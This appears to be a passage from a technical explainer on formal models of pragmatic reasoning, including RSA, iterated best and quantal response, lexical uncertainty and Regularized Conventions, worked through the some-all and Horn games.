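Relative entropy is 0 when the two tables are identical and grows as they diverge. By this measure, the recursion at $\alpha = 1$ changes the lexicon only as much as needed to reach the required totals.

Priors and costs cancel from the cross-ratio, but they still affect the policies through the totals, and the effects can be strange. Suppose Sally wants mild curry 80% of the time, the words are free and the lexicon has the original cross-ratio of 81. Because the words are free, she uses each word half the time in the limit, so she says "hot" on 38% of the occasions when she wants mild. A literal Robin who hears "hot" gives mild a probability of 0.31, but in the limit he gives it 0.61.

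Wang and colleagues describe the same limit as a problem of optimal transport. Gaspard Monge posed the original version in 1781, asking how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here the speaker distributes the probability of the meanings over the utterances. Using $u$ for $m$ has a transport cost $C(m,u)$, which is $-\log L_0(m \mid u)$ plus any expense of the utterance itself. She chooses the table with the right totals that minimizes

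$$\sum_{m,u} P(m,u)\, C(m,u) - \frac{1}{\gamma} H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the table and $\gamma$ sets how strongly she favours low transport costs. When utterances are free, the solution comes from raising every entry of $L_0$ to the power $\gamma$ once and then applying the Sinkhorn–Knopp alternation with the required totals. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is the limit of RSA at $\alpha = 1$. For other values the two models separate, because RSA applies its power in every round. Zaslavsky and colleagues make the same point when they note that the transport account covers only a single round of RSA in general.

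When $\gamma = 1$ and the lexicon has no zeros, the limit changes smoothly with the lexicon, so players whose lexicons differ slightly end up with slightly different policies. A speaker who misjudges how many rounds her listener has gone through still reaches the same limit, because all the listeners in the chain have the same cross-ratios. In simulations with random 100 × 100 tables, Wang and colleagues altered 3% of the entries in one player's table. As the alterations grew, players who had iterated to the limit kept more of their success than players who had stopped after one step.

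### Above 1, the starting side selects the code

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, $\log R_t$ grows without limit in whichever direction it started. With two equally likely meanings and two free utterances, the players reach the ordinary code if $R_0$ is above 1 and the reversed code if it is below 1. (At exactly 1 the logarithm is zero and stays there.)

Both errors must go to zero, although a diverging $R$ alone shows only that their product does. Suppose Sally used "mild" for almost everything. If $R$ were large, hearing "hot" would make Robin almost certain that she wanted hot curry, while hearing "mild" would leave him at nearly even odds. Sally would therefore say "hot" more often when she wanted hot curry, and the pooling would end.

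IBR has the same boundary in this game, because the cross-ratio is above 1 exactly when Robin cooks mild more often on hearing "mild" than on hearing "hot". A soft speaker with $\alpha$ above 1 therefore ends up with the same code as a speaker who always chooses the best word, but takes longer to reach it. If Robin starts with a belief of 0.51 in the usual meanings, he needs six rounds to reach 0.9 at $\alpha = 2$ and 22 at $\alpha = 1.2$.

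Zaslavsky and colleagues identify 1 as the critical value by a different route. They assume equally likely meanings, equal costs, as many utterances as meanings and no zeros in the lexicon, and ask which policies maximize the RSA sum. With free utterances, the sum can never exceed

$$(\alpha - 1)\, I_S(M;U) + H_S(U) - \alpha H(M)$$

where $H(M)$ is the entropy of the prior. Below 1, the coefficient of the mutual information is negative, so the best policies convey nothing. Above 1, the coefficient is positive, and the best policies convey everything. With $n$ meanings, the highest possible sum is $(1-\alpha)\log n$ in the first case and 0 in the second.

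That proposition identifies the policies with the highest score, whereas the cross-ratio law describes how policies change during the recursion. Below 1, the law is the stronger result because it shows that the players reach the uninformative policies. Above 1, the proposition gives every one-to-one code the same score of 0, so it cannot explain why English speakers use "mild" to mean mild. For two meanings and two utterances, the law explains this from the initial lexicon.

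The critical value changes if the listener also sharpens his beliefs. *Bayesian Inverse Contextual Reasoning for Heterogeneous Semantics-Native Communication* (Seo, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model for artificial agents that exchange symbols to coordinate their actions, with separate rationality parameters for the speaker and the listener. Each full round multiplies $\log R$ by the product of the two parameters. A slightly careless speaker with $\alpha = 0.8$ can therefore still reach a one-to-one code if her listener's parameter is above 1.25. When both parameters are 1, the recursion is again Sinkhorn scaling, as *Semantics-Native Communication with Contextual Reasoning* (2021) points out for an earlier version of the model.

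### Zeros and the some-all game

In the some-all game, "all" is false of the meaning "some but not all", so the lexicon contains a zero and the cross-ratio is infinite from the start. Raising infinity to a positive power leaves it infinite, so the law gives no information about the limit, but the recursion is simple enough to solve directly.

Let $x$ be the probability that the listener gives to the meaning "all" when he hears "some". The word "all" always makes him certain. A speaker who means "all" therefore gives "some" a weight of $x^\alpha$ and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" with probability $x^\alpha/(1+x^\alpha)$. A speaker who means "some but not all" can only say "some". Applying Bayes' rule with equally likely meanings, the next listener's probability $x'$ satisfies:

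$$\frac{1}{x'} = 2 + \left(\frac{1}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The literal listener starts with $x = 1/2$, and the first listener in the chain from the literal speaker starts with $x = 1/3$. Successive listeners in each chain then have these values:

| $\alpha$ | From the literal listener (depths 0, 2, 4, 6) | From the literal speaker (depths 1, 3, 5, 7) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.27, 0.25, 0.25 | 1/4 |
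| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 | 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.17, 0.03, 0.0007 | 0.33, 0.09, 0.008, 0.00007 | 0 |

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto use the chain that starts from the literal listener at $\alpha = 1$ to illustrate how two cooperating players can convey something that neither could convey by literal meaning alone.

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the players keep part of the implicature however long they reason. A listener who hears "some" ends up assigning probability 0.75 to "some but not all", because a speaker who means that can never say "all". At $\alpha = 0.9$ this probability rises to about 0.90. Zaslavsky and colleagues find the same behaviour in their three-face game, where zeros in the lexicon keep the players from becoming completely uninformative at low $\alpha$.

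The positive entries matter much less here. If "some" applied to the meaning "all" only to degree 0.3, the early listeners would draw a stronger implicature, but the limits in the table would be the same. At $\alpha = 1$, this follows from a general result by Wang, Paranamana and Shafto. In a square table with a positive diagonal, entries that lie on no positive diagonal slow convergence but don't affect the limit. The entry for saying "some" when the meaning is "all" is one of these, because a one-to-one code that included it would have to use "all" for "some but not all", and that entry is zero.

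The same reasoning covers longer scales. Suppose there are three apples, any number of which may be red, and each number word from zero to three is literally true of that number or more. The lexicon is triangular and has only one positive diagonal, which pairs each word with exactly its number. Wang and colleagues calculate that a speaker and listener who stop after one round at $\alpha = 1$ succeed half the time, while those who iterate fully reach the exact meanings and always succeed.

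Using a zero to approximate "almost never" gives nearly the same predictions for the first round, but it can change the limit completely. Suppose "all" applies to "some but not all" to degree 0.01, perhaps because people exaggerate. The cross-ratio is now 100. At $\alpha = 0.5$, $x$ starts at 0.50 for the literal listener, falls to 0.32, then rises to 0.37, 0.43 and eventually back to 0.50, so the implicature appears in the first round and then fades. At $\alpha = 1$, the limit of $x$ is 1/11 instead of 0, and the probability that a listener who hears "all" assigns to the "all" state falls from 0.99 to 10/11.

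### What a large cross-ratio leaves open

When the rationality parameter α is above 1, the cross-ratio determines the outcome only in the simplest game. If the utterances have unequal costs, the cross-ratio can diverge even though the speaker almost never uses one of them.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, "mild" has no cost and "hot" has a cost of 2. If Robin starts with a belief of 0.9 in the usual meanings, a Sally who wants hot curry says "hot" 60% of the time in the first round, then 18%, 8% and finally about 7%. When she says "hot", Robin is certain what she wants, but she usually says "mild", which leaves him almost evenly divided. If he starts with a belief of 0.99, "mild" is so unlikely to get her hot curry that she says "hot" despite its cost, and the players reach the one-to-one code. Both starting points have cross-ratios well above 1, so how often Sally ends up saying "hot" depends on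 the lexicon's strength as well as its direction.

The policies with a nearly unused word score higher than the one-to-one code on the sum that RSA maximizes (−1.35 versus −2), because of the utterance cost of "hot".

An unequal prior can have a similar effect when both words have zero cost. In the example where Sally wants mild curry 80% of the time, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.2 makes the cross-ratio diverge, but she still says "hot" about a third of the time when she wants mild. At $\alpha = 2$, the players reach the one-to-one code.

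Larger lexicons have many cross-ratios, one for each pair of meanings and pair of utterances. They all obey the law, but they needn't point to one code. Wang and colleagues have a clear answer for their transport model. As $\gamma$ grows, with equal totals, the solution concentrates on the leading diagonal, the one-to-one code whose entries have the largest product. It's tempting to carry this over to RSA, but RSA can miss the leading diagonal. Consider a graded lexicon for the flags:

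| Instruction | red | orange | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The leading diagonal uses red for "stop", green for "left" and orange for "right". Its product is 0.128, twice that of any other code. With equally likely instructions and free flags, RSA reaches this code from the literal listener when $\alpha$ is 2. The probability that the speaker uses orange for "right" rises from 0.13 to 0.15, 0.25, 0.47 and eventually 1. When $\alpha$ is 4, this probability starts at 0.02, falls to 0.0001 in the next round and stays near 0. The players settle on the code that succeeds two thirds of the time, with orange as a second flag for "stop".

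The more rational speaker does worse because she stops using orange for "right" before the driver has come to associate the two. This can't happen in the transport model, because the totals force her to use every flag equally often. In larger games, a modeller therefore can't work out RSA's limit from the cross-ratios alone and has to run the recursion.

The transport model has its own weakness at high $\gamma$. If two diagonals have equal products, a tiny change in the lexicon determines which product becomes larger. Wang and colleagues give an example of two versions of a table, each within 2% of the original, that produce clearly different limits. Two players with those versions would understand each other reasonably well at $\gamma = 1$ but increasingly badly as $\gamma$ rises.

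### Iterated quantal response

Iterated quantal response is a model between IBR and RSA. Its players choose softly, as in RSA, but they care about the probability of success itself, as in IBR, instead of its logarithm. ("Quantal response" is the economists' name for a soft response.) The rules are:

$$S(u \mid m) \propto \exp\bigl(\lambda\,[L(m \mid u) - c(u)]\bigr)$$
$$L(m \mid u) \propto \exp\bigl(\lambda\, \mu(m \mid u)\bigr)$$

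Here $\mu(m \mid u)$ is the listener's belief after applying Bayes' rule to the speaker's policy. The speaker can say false things because a failed message gives her a payoff of 0 rather than minus infinity. The lexicon therefore affects only the literal players at depth 0, and its zeros do not constrain players at greater depths.

In the some-all game with equally likely meanings and no penalty on either utterance, let $l_1$ be the probability that the listener interprets "some" as "some but not all", and $l_2$ the probability that he interprets "all" as "all". A speaker who means "some but not all" succeeds with probability $l_1$ if she says "some" and $1 - l_2$ if she says "all", a difference of $l_1 + l_2 - 1$. A speaker who means "all" gains the same amount by saying "all" instead of "some". The speaker therefore uses "some" for "some but not all" and "all" for "all" with the same probability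 $s$, so the asymmetry between the words disappears after one step.

From then on, one number describes each player. Let $b = 2s - 1$ for the speaker and $a = 2l - 1$ for the listener, where $l$ is the probability that he gives either word its usual interpretation. Each number is 0 for babbling, 1 for the ordinary code and −1 for the reversed code. The two rules become:

$$b = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda a}{2}\right), \qquad a' = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda b}{2}\right)$$

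Near zero, $\tanh(z)$ is approximately $z$, so each step multiplies a small departure from babbling by $\lambda/2$. The departure shrinks to zero if $\lambda$ is 2 or less, but if $\lambda$ is greater than 2, it grows until it reaches a positive or negative solution of $a = \tanh(\lambda a/2)$. The literal listener has $l_1 = 1/2$ and $l_2 = 1$, which gives "some" and "all" a small bias towards their ordinary use, so the players reach the positive solution. The chain that starts from the literal speaker has a bias in the same direction.

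The listener ends up giving "some" its usual interpretation with probability 0.93 at $\lambda = 3$ and 0.99 at $\lambda = 5$. At $\lambda = 1$, both words become meaningless. RSA at $\alpha = 0.5$ is also below its threshold, but the zero in its lexicon preserves the meaning of "all" and part of the implicature.

In iterated quantal response, the speaker's log cross-ratio is $\lambda$ times the sum of two probabilities minus the sum of two others, so it can never exceed $2\lambda$. The players therefore settle on codes with a permanent error rate, whereas in RSA the errors keep shrinking. The iterated quantal response threshold of 2 depends on the game. If success were worth 10 points instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.2. With ten equally likely meanings and ten free utterances, small departures from babbling die out unless $\lambda$ exceeds 10, because each utterance starts with a tenth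 of the probability. The RSA threshold for a lexicon without zeros is 1 in all these cases.

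## When the lexicon favours no outcome: the Horn game

In the some-all game, the lexicon distinguishes the two words. Other pairs of expressions have the same or nearly the same literal meaning but still convey different things. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests a roundabout one. Linguists call this a manner implicature because it comes from the speaker's wording. In 1984 Laurence Horn described the general pattern as a division of pragmatic labor, in which speakers use short, ordinary expressions for ordinary situations and longer ones for unusual situations. Jäger and Ebert quote Stephen Levinson's version, "What is said in an abnormal way isn't normal."

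Some of these inferences may come from the history of the language. Franke accepts that "cause to die" could have acquired its meaning gradually, because "kill" already covered the usual case. But history can't explain why "The corners of Sue's lips turned slightly upwards" suggests that Sue faked a smile. Few listeners have heard that sentence before, so they must work out the inference on the spot.

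### The game and its equilibria

The Horn game has a common meaning, a rare meaning, and two utterances, one costlier than the other. Both utterances are literally true of both meanings. Jäger and Ebert give the common meaning a prior probability of 3/4. In their example, success is worth 5 points, the costlier utterance costs 1 point, and the other costs nothing. This is equivalent to a cost of 0.2 when success is worth 1.

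Three of the game's equilibria matter here:

| Speaker's policy | Probability of success | Speaker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| cheap for the common meaning, costly for the rare one | 1 | 0.95 |
| costly for the common meaning, cheap for the rare one | 1 | 0.85 |
| cheap for both | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first is the pairing Horn described. It is also the most efficient, because the speaker seldom needs the costly utterance. In the third, the listener always chooses the common meaning, even after hearing the costly utterance, so the speaker has no reason to use it.

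The economist and linguist Prashant Parikh argued that players choose the first code, the efficient one, because it stands out. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, object that this account doesn't independently explain why the efficient code stands out. They also point out that evolutionary models, in which populations drift towards the efficient code, don't explain how two people can reach it in a single exchange.

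### Why RSA never breaks the tie

RSA can't derive the pairing at any depth. Every entry in the lexicon is 1, so the cross-ratio starts at 1, and the recursion keeps it at 1 for any $\alpha$. Changing the prior or the costs makes no difference, although only they make one pairing better than the other.

With the numbers above and $\alpha = 4$, the speaker says the costly utterance 31% of the time, whichever meaning she has in mind. Hearing it therefore tells the listener nothing about her meaning, and he keeps his prior of 3/4 for the common one. The next speaker faces the same listener as before, so further iterations change nothing. Starting from the literal speaker gives the same result, because she chooses evenly between the utterances whatever her meaning.

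Bergen and colleagues prove a more general version by induction. Take any two utterances $u$ and $u'$ with the same literal meaning. The literal listener interprets them identically. If the listener at some later depth also does so, the next speaker's utilities for them differ only in cost, and for every meaning $m$:

$$S(u \mid m) = e^{\alpha[c(u') - c(u)]}\, S(u' \mid m)$$

The factor in front is the same for every meaning, so it cancels when the next listener applies Bayes' rule, and he also interprets the two utterances identically.

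This proof covers some cases that the cross-ratio argument doesn't. If both utterances are false of some third meaning, for example, the cross-ratios involving that meaning are 0/0, but the induction still works. It also covers speakers who are unsure of the state of the world.

The cross-ratio better shows what happens near the tie. Suppose the costly utterance applies to the rare meaning only to degree 0.98, while the other three entries remain 1. The cross-ratio is then 0.98, and with $\alpha = 4$ the players end up with the reversed code, in which the speaker uses the costly utterance three times in four. A 2% bias in the lexicon decides the outcome, and neither the prior nor the cost moves the players back towards the efficient code.

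### How IBR uses the unexpected utterance

IBR does derive the pairing. The table follows the chain from the literal listener, with Jäger and Ebert's numbers and unbiased beliefs:

| Depth | Policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | listener: interprets both utterances as the common meaning |
| 1 | speaker: says the cheap utterance for both meanings |
| 2 | listener: interprets the cheap utterance as the common meaning and the costly one as either |
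| 3 | speaker: says the cheap utterance for the common meaning and the costly one for the rare meaning |
| 4 | listener: interprets the cheap utterance as the common meaning and the costly one as the rare meaning |

The literal listener chooses the more probable meaning whatever he hears. The depth-1 speaker therefore can't convey the rare meaning, so she always uses the less costly utterance. As a result, the depth-2 listener doesn't expect the costly utterance, and if he hears it, he may choose either meaning under both Franke's rules and Jäger and Ebert's.

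The depth-3 speaker expects the listener to choose each meaning with probability 1/2 when he hears the costly utterance. For the common meaning, the cheap utterance earns her 1 and the costly one 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For the rare meaning, the cheap utterance earns her 0 and the costly one 0.3. She therefore uses the costly utterance only for the rare meaning, and the next listener interprets it that way. The chain that starts from the literal speaker reaches the same code one step later, because the listener who responds to her behaves like the literal listener.

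With cautious beliefs, a depth-3 speaker may use either utterance for the rare meaning, depending on how likely she thinks the listener is to understand the costly one. But no depth-3 speaker uses the costly utterance for the common meaning, so the depth-4 listener still concludes that it has the rare one. Jäger and Ebert paraphrase the listener's first thought about a speaker who uses it as "she must have something in mind which I hadn't thought of".

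The derivation depends on a convention about ties. The depth-2 listener believes that he will never hear the costly utterance, so every way of interpreting it has the same expected payoff. If players kept their current policy whenever it was still a best response, he would keep interpreting the costly utterance as the common meaning. The chain would then stop with the speaker using the cheap utterance for everything. The same would happen if he fell back on the literal meaning and chose the interpretation with the higher prior. Both rules are consistent with best response, so best response alone doesn't select the pairing.

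Still, the convention requires only a weak assumption. The depth-3 speaker will try the costly utterance for the rare meaning as long as the listener's chance of understanding it exceeds its cost of 0.2, and even a listener who guessed in proportion to the prior would have a chance of 1/4. Franke's refined rule for unexpected messages, under which the listener asks who could have gained by sending one, gives the listener a reason to favour the rare meaning. Only a speaker with the rare meaning could gain, since she earns nothing from the cheap utterance and would earn 0.8 if the listener understood the costly one. A speaker with the common meaning already earns 1 from the cheap utterance and could earn at most 0.8 from the costly one. The listener can therefore infer the rare meaning at depth 2, which explains the implicature better than an arbitrary choice between tied options.

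A more serious weakness is that the derivation requires the costly utterance to have a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the depth-1 speaker says it by mistake once in a thousand conversations, at the same rate for both meanings. Bayes' rule then applies, so the listener returns to his prior and chooses the common meaning, and the derivation fails.

### Soft responses and the amended rule

In iterated quantal response, such mistakes are part of the model. The speaker gives every utterance some probability, so no utterance is unexpected. With $\lambda = 5$, she says the costly utterance 27% of the time for either meaning, so the listener's belief stays at the prior. He chooses the common meaning 92% of the time whichever utterance he hears. Further rounds repeat these policies.

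According to Bergen and colleagues, Franke and Jäger repaired the model in 2013 by making players explore more and choose less carefully when they expect little from every option. An ordinary soft response depends only on the differences between the options' values. The costly utterance is worse by 0.2 for both meanings, so the ordinary speaker avoids it equally for both. The amended response also depends on how good the options are. A speaker with the rare meaning expects the listener to misunderstand her whatever she says, so she is more willing to try the costly utterance.

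A simplified calculation shows how this breaks the tie. Suppose the speaker's parameter is 5 when she has the common meaning in mind and 1 when she has the rare one, while the listener's is always 5. She then uses the costly utterance 27% of the time for the common meaning and 45% of the time for the rare one. The first listener after her, on hearing it, raises his belief in the rare meaning from 0.25 to 0.36. For the next two listeners, this belief is 0.52 and 0.88.

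Bergen and colleagues note that the same change would work in RSA, unlike the IBR solution, which requires an utterance with zero probability. Their main reservation is that the rule implies people with poor options choose less carefully in other situations too, and they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

### Uncertainty about the lexicon

Bergen and colleagues prefer to change the starting point. In their model, which they call lexical uncertainty, the listener doesn't know exactly which lexicon the speaker has in mind. He considers every way of narrowing the ordinary literal meanings, provided that each utterance remains true of at least one meaning. In the Horn game, each utterance could be true of both meanings, only the common one or only the rare one. That makes nine possible lexicons, and he considers them equally likely. (The model also includes a very expensive utterance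 that is true of everything, so that the speaker always has something true to say.)

The calculation begins with a separate literal listener for each lexicon. A depth-1 speaker who knows the lexicon responds to the corresponding literal listener in the usual RSA way. The depth-2 listener then averages over the nine speakers:

$$L_2(m \mid u) \propto p(m) \sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\, S_1(u \mid m, \ell)$$

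The players at greater depths follow the ordinary RSA rules.

Bergen and colleagues work through an example in which the common meaning has a prior of 2/3, the costly utterance costs 1 more than the cheap one, and $\alpha$ is 4. These are the speaker's policies in the four lexicons that narrow only one utterance:

| Lexicon | Says the costly utterance for the common meaning | Says it for the rare meaning |
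|---|---|---|
| costly means only rare; cheap means either | 0 | 0.60 |
| costly means only common; cheap means either | 0.08 | 0 |
| cheap means only common; costly means either | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| cheap means only rare; costly means either | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The important difference is between the first two rows. In both, the costly utterance is precise and the less costly one is vague. On hearing the vague utterance, the literal listener gives the rare meaning a probability of only 1/3, so a speaker with that meaning often chooses the precise one. A speaker with the common meaning seldom does, because the listener already gives her meaning a probability of 2/3. The last two rows almost cancel out, as do the other five lexicons.

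On average over all nine, the speaker uses the costly utterance 29% of the time for the rare meaning and 24% for the common one. The cross-ratio of her averaged policy is about 1.36 instead of 1. The prior and the costs no longer cancel because averaging several tables is different from rescaling the rows and columns of one.

From then on, the ordinary recursion amplifies the difference:

| Listener's depth | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
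|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| belief in the rare meaning on hearing the costly utterance | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| belief in the rare meaning on hearing the cheap utterance | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Bergen and colleagues find the same pattern for every finite $\alpha$ above 1, the range in which the recursion amplifies a cross-ratio. However, the listener learns the association more easily than the speaker adopts it. If the difference in cost between the two utterances were 2 instead of 1, the listener would still become certain that the costly one had the rare meaning, but the speaker would use it for that meaning only about 3% of the time.

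The listener must average over speakers who each use a definite lexicon. If the literal listener did the averaging instead, he would interpret both utterances identically and the tie would return. The weights on the lexicons also matter. If the listener doubles the weight of the lexicon in the last row of the earlier table, in which the low-cost utterance has only the rare meaning, the cross-ratio falls to about 0.78 and the recursion strengthens the wrong association. Equal weights are a natural choice when the utterances differ only in cost, but they are an assumption about where the players start.

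Lexical uncertainty explains more than the Horn game. It preserves the implicature from "some" to "not all", and it explains why "some or all of the students passed" suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether all of them did. Literally, "some or all" means the same as "some", so plain RSA must interpret the two phrases identically. With lexical uncertainty, the listener thinks that one of them might mean "some but not all". A speaker who doesn't know the results can't safely use the narrowed phrase, so she uses the other one. A speaker who knows that only some passed prefers "some" either way, because it is precise if narrowed and shorter if not. The longer phrase therefore suggests that the speaker doesn't know, even when her possible states of knowledge are equally likely beforehand.

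Bergen and colleagues tested this inference by telling people that Laura had received ten letters and might not have had time to look in all of them for cheques. More people concluded that she had looked in all ten when she said that "some" of the letters had cheques inside than when she said that "some or all" of them did.

Narrowing the meanings of whole utterances isn't enough for every case. "Warm or scalding" suggests "but not hot", while "warm or hot" doesn't, although the phrases are equally long and, on the usual analysis, have the same literal meaning. To distinguish the phrases, Bergen and colleagues had to let the listener narrow the meanings of individual words before combining them.

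### Three meanings and three utterances

Franke extends the IBR result to any number of meanings. If there are as many utterances as meanings, the model pairs the cheapest utterance with the most common meaning, the next cheapest with the next most common, and so on. Suppose three meanings have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and three utterances cost 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With unbiased beliefs, the listeners' interpretations develop as follows:

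| Listener's depth | Cheapest utterance | Middle utterance | Costliest utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | most common | most common | most common |
| 2 | most common | any | any |
| 4 | most common | middle | any |
| 6 | most common | middle | rarest |

The depth-1 speaker uses only the lowest-cost utterance, so the other two become unexpected. At depth 3, either of them has a one-in-three chance of conveying each of the two less common meanings. The speaker uses the middle-cost utterance for both, because its expected payoff is 0.23, compared with 0.13 for the highest-cost one. The depth-4 listener then interprets the middle-cost utterance as the more probable of those two meanings. The depth-5 speaker therefore has only the highest-cost utterance left for the rarest meaning, and the depth-6 listener interprets it that way.

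Franke states that the most costly utterance must cost less than 1. That is enough if costs only break ties. But if the speaker subtracts costs from her payoff, as in the calculation above, each utterance must cost less than its chance of success when it is first unexpected, which is 1/3 here. At a cost of 0.4, the speaker would never try the most costly utterance, and the rarest meaning would still have no utterance of its own.

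With cautious beliefs, the players pair only the cheapest utterance with the most common meaning. At depth 3, a speaker with either of the less common meanings may think that the listener will understand the middle utterance, the costliest one or neither, so she might use any of the three. The depth-4 listener can rule out the most common meaning when he hears the middle or costliest utterance, but he can't tell which of the other two she intends. The next speaker has the same choices as before, so the chain has reached a fixed point. This problem doesn't arise in the two-meaning game, because ruling out the common meaning leaves only one.

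These predictions matter because the linguists Beaver and Lee argued in 2004 that languages show no such longer pairings. They were criticizing bidirectional optimality theory, which ranks pairs of forms and meanings instead of modelling players' choices. In the Horn game, the theory first selects the best pair, which joins the form that is easier to produce with the common meaning. That pair blocks the two pairs that share its form or its meaning, leaving the harder form to pair with the rare meaning. With three forms and three meanings, the same procedure continues for another round, as IBR does under unbiased beliefs.

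One of Franke's two replies is that IBR also describes people who stop reasoning early, and experiments suggest that most people take only a few steps. But the simple Horn pairing requires a depth-4 listener under the basic rule, and the three-way pairing needs only two more steps. People who stop after one or two rounds would reach neither, so this reply can't easily explain why languages have the simple pairing but not the three-way one.

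The other reply, which seems more plausible, is that the game is seldom clear in conversation. A listener would have to believe that the speaker had the same list of increasingly complex alternatives in mind, even though the expressions might have little to do with each other. Someone who hears "caused the sheriff to die" can easily think of "killed", but has no obvious third phrase or third kind of killing to compare.

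An experiment supports this second reply. Bergen and colleagues report that participants coordinated on the full pairing in a one-shot game with three meanings of different frequency and three utterances of different cost. They may have matched the order of the costs to the order of the frequencies without following the chain. Either way, the result is a problem for cautious beliefs, under which the middle and costliest utterances remain interchangeable.

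## Replacing the starting point by a penalty for leaving the default semantics

Bergen and colleagues repaired RSA in the Horn game by changing where the reasoning starts. Jacob and colleagues wanted a model that doesn't depend on a starting point. In their Regularized Conventions model (ReCo), the speaker and listener look for policies that work well together, and the model penalizes each player for departing from the usual meanings of words.

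### The criticism of iteration

Jacob and colleagues object that IBR and RSA define good communication as the output of a procedure run from a particular starting point, so the result can depend on the initial policy and the number of rounds. In their 2023 preprint, they added that the convergence of both models "remains poorly understood". In the version published in 2024, they limited this remark to "all but the simplest settings" and cited work by Zaslavsky and colleagues on what RSA optimizes.

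The complaint about sensitivity is fair, because with $\alpha$ above 1, a tiny change in Robin's initial belief can lead RSA to the reversed code. The number of rounds also matters. In the game with three faces, Zaslavsky and colleagues found that RSA's match with people's answers improves for a few rounds and then gets worse, so a modeller has to choose where to stop.

The complaint about convergence was too strong even in 2023. By then Franke had proved that IBR converges when players share payoffs and split ties evenly, mathematicians had worked out the limits of RSA at $\alpha = 1$, and Zaslavsky and colleagues had found the objective that RSA increases. The criticism holds best for larger lexicons with $\alpha$ above 1, where a modeller still has to run the recursion to see where it ends up.

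### What the players maximize

ReCo starts from a default semantics, a pair of reference policies $\tau_S$ and $\tau_L$ that describe how people would ordinarily speak and interpret, whatever the present context. Each player maximizes:

$$\tilde u_S = \text{expected success} - \text{expected cost} - \lambda_S\, D(\pi_S \,\|\, \tau_S)$$
$$\tilde u_L = \text{expected success} - \lambda_L\, D(\pi_L \,\|\, \tau_L)$$

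Here $D$ is relative entropy, summed over the rows of the policy table. A large $\lambda$ keeps a player near the default, and a small one lets the player depart from it for a small gain. This is the opposite of iterated quantal response, where a larger $\lambda$ means sharper choices. If the default gives an option zero probability, the penalty for using it is infinite, so a literal default rules out false utterances at any $\lambda$.

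In equilibrium, each player's policy is the default reweighted by what each option gains:

$$S(u \mid m) \propto \tau_S(u \mid m)\, \exp\left(\frac{p(m)\,[L(m \mid u) - c(u)]}{\lambda_S}\right)$$
$$L(m \mid u) \propto \tau_L(m \mid u)\, \exp\left(\frac{p(m)\, S(u \mid m)}{\lambda_L}\right)$$

The some-all game shows the model at its best. Take the literal speaker and literal listener as the default, with equally likely meanings, free utterances and the same $\lambda$ for both players. Let $w$ be the probability that the listener interprets "some" as "some but not all". In equilibrium, the speaker says "all" for "all" with the same probability, and:

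$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w/(2\lambda)}}$$

For each $\lambda$ this equation has exactly one solution:

| $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The strength of the implicature therefore depends only on $\lambda$. The players don't need a fixed depth of reasoning, and the equilibrium in which the listener always concludes "all" no longer exists.

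ReCo has more in common with RSA than the criticism suggests. Both models have a quantity that each player's response increases, and in both it can have several peaks. In ReCo, this quantity is expected success minus expected cost minus both players' penalties. Neither player can affect the other's penalty, and the listener can't affect the cost, so any change that improves one player's objective raises the quantity by the same amount.

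### The piKL-Hedge update

Jacob and colleagues find an equilibrium with an algorithm called piKL-Hedge. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game that mixes cooperation and competition. Programs that search only for strong moves tend to play in ways that people find strange, so the algorithm penalizes moves that human players would rarely make. A program with a light penalty scored about 5% higher than one with no penalty and predicted human moves better.

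In ReCo, the speaker's policy in round $t+1$ is:

$$S^{(t+1)}(u \mid m) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p(m)\,[\bar L^{(t)}(m \mid u) - c(u)] + \lambda_S \log \tau_S(u \mid m)}{1/(\eta t) + \lambda_S}\right)$$

The first term in the numerator is the probability of the meaning times what the utterance would earn her against $\bar L^{(t)}$, the average of all the listener's policies so far. The second term shifts her choices towards the default. The $\eta$ in the denominator is a learning rate. At first $1/(\eta t)$ is large, so her choices are nearly even. As $t$ grows, $1/(\eta t)$ approaches zero and the rule approaches the equilibrium condition given earlier.

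The listener does the same with the speaker's average policy:

$$L^{(t+1)}(m \mid u) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p(m)\, \bar S^{(t)}(u \mid m) + \lambda_L \log \tau_L(m \mid u)}{1/(\eta t) + \lambda_L}\right)$$

Both players then update their averages:

$$\bar S^{(t+1)} = \frac{t}{t+1}\, \bar S^{(t)} + \frac{1}{t+1}\, S^{(t+1)}, \qquad \bar L^{(t+1)} = \frac{t}{t+1}\, \bar L^{(t)} + \frac{1}{t+1}\, L^{(t+1)}$$

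In round 100, a new policy makes up only 1% of the average, so a sudden change by one player no longer makes the other overreact.

The procedure still has a starting point. In the first round the denominator is infinite, so both players choose evenly among the options the default allows. The number of rounds can also matter. Jacob and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1 and ran 2,000 rounds, after which $1/(\eta t)$ is still 0.005. They tried values of $\lambda$ well below that, and for those values the number of rounds limits how sharp the policies become.

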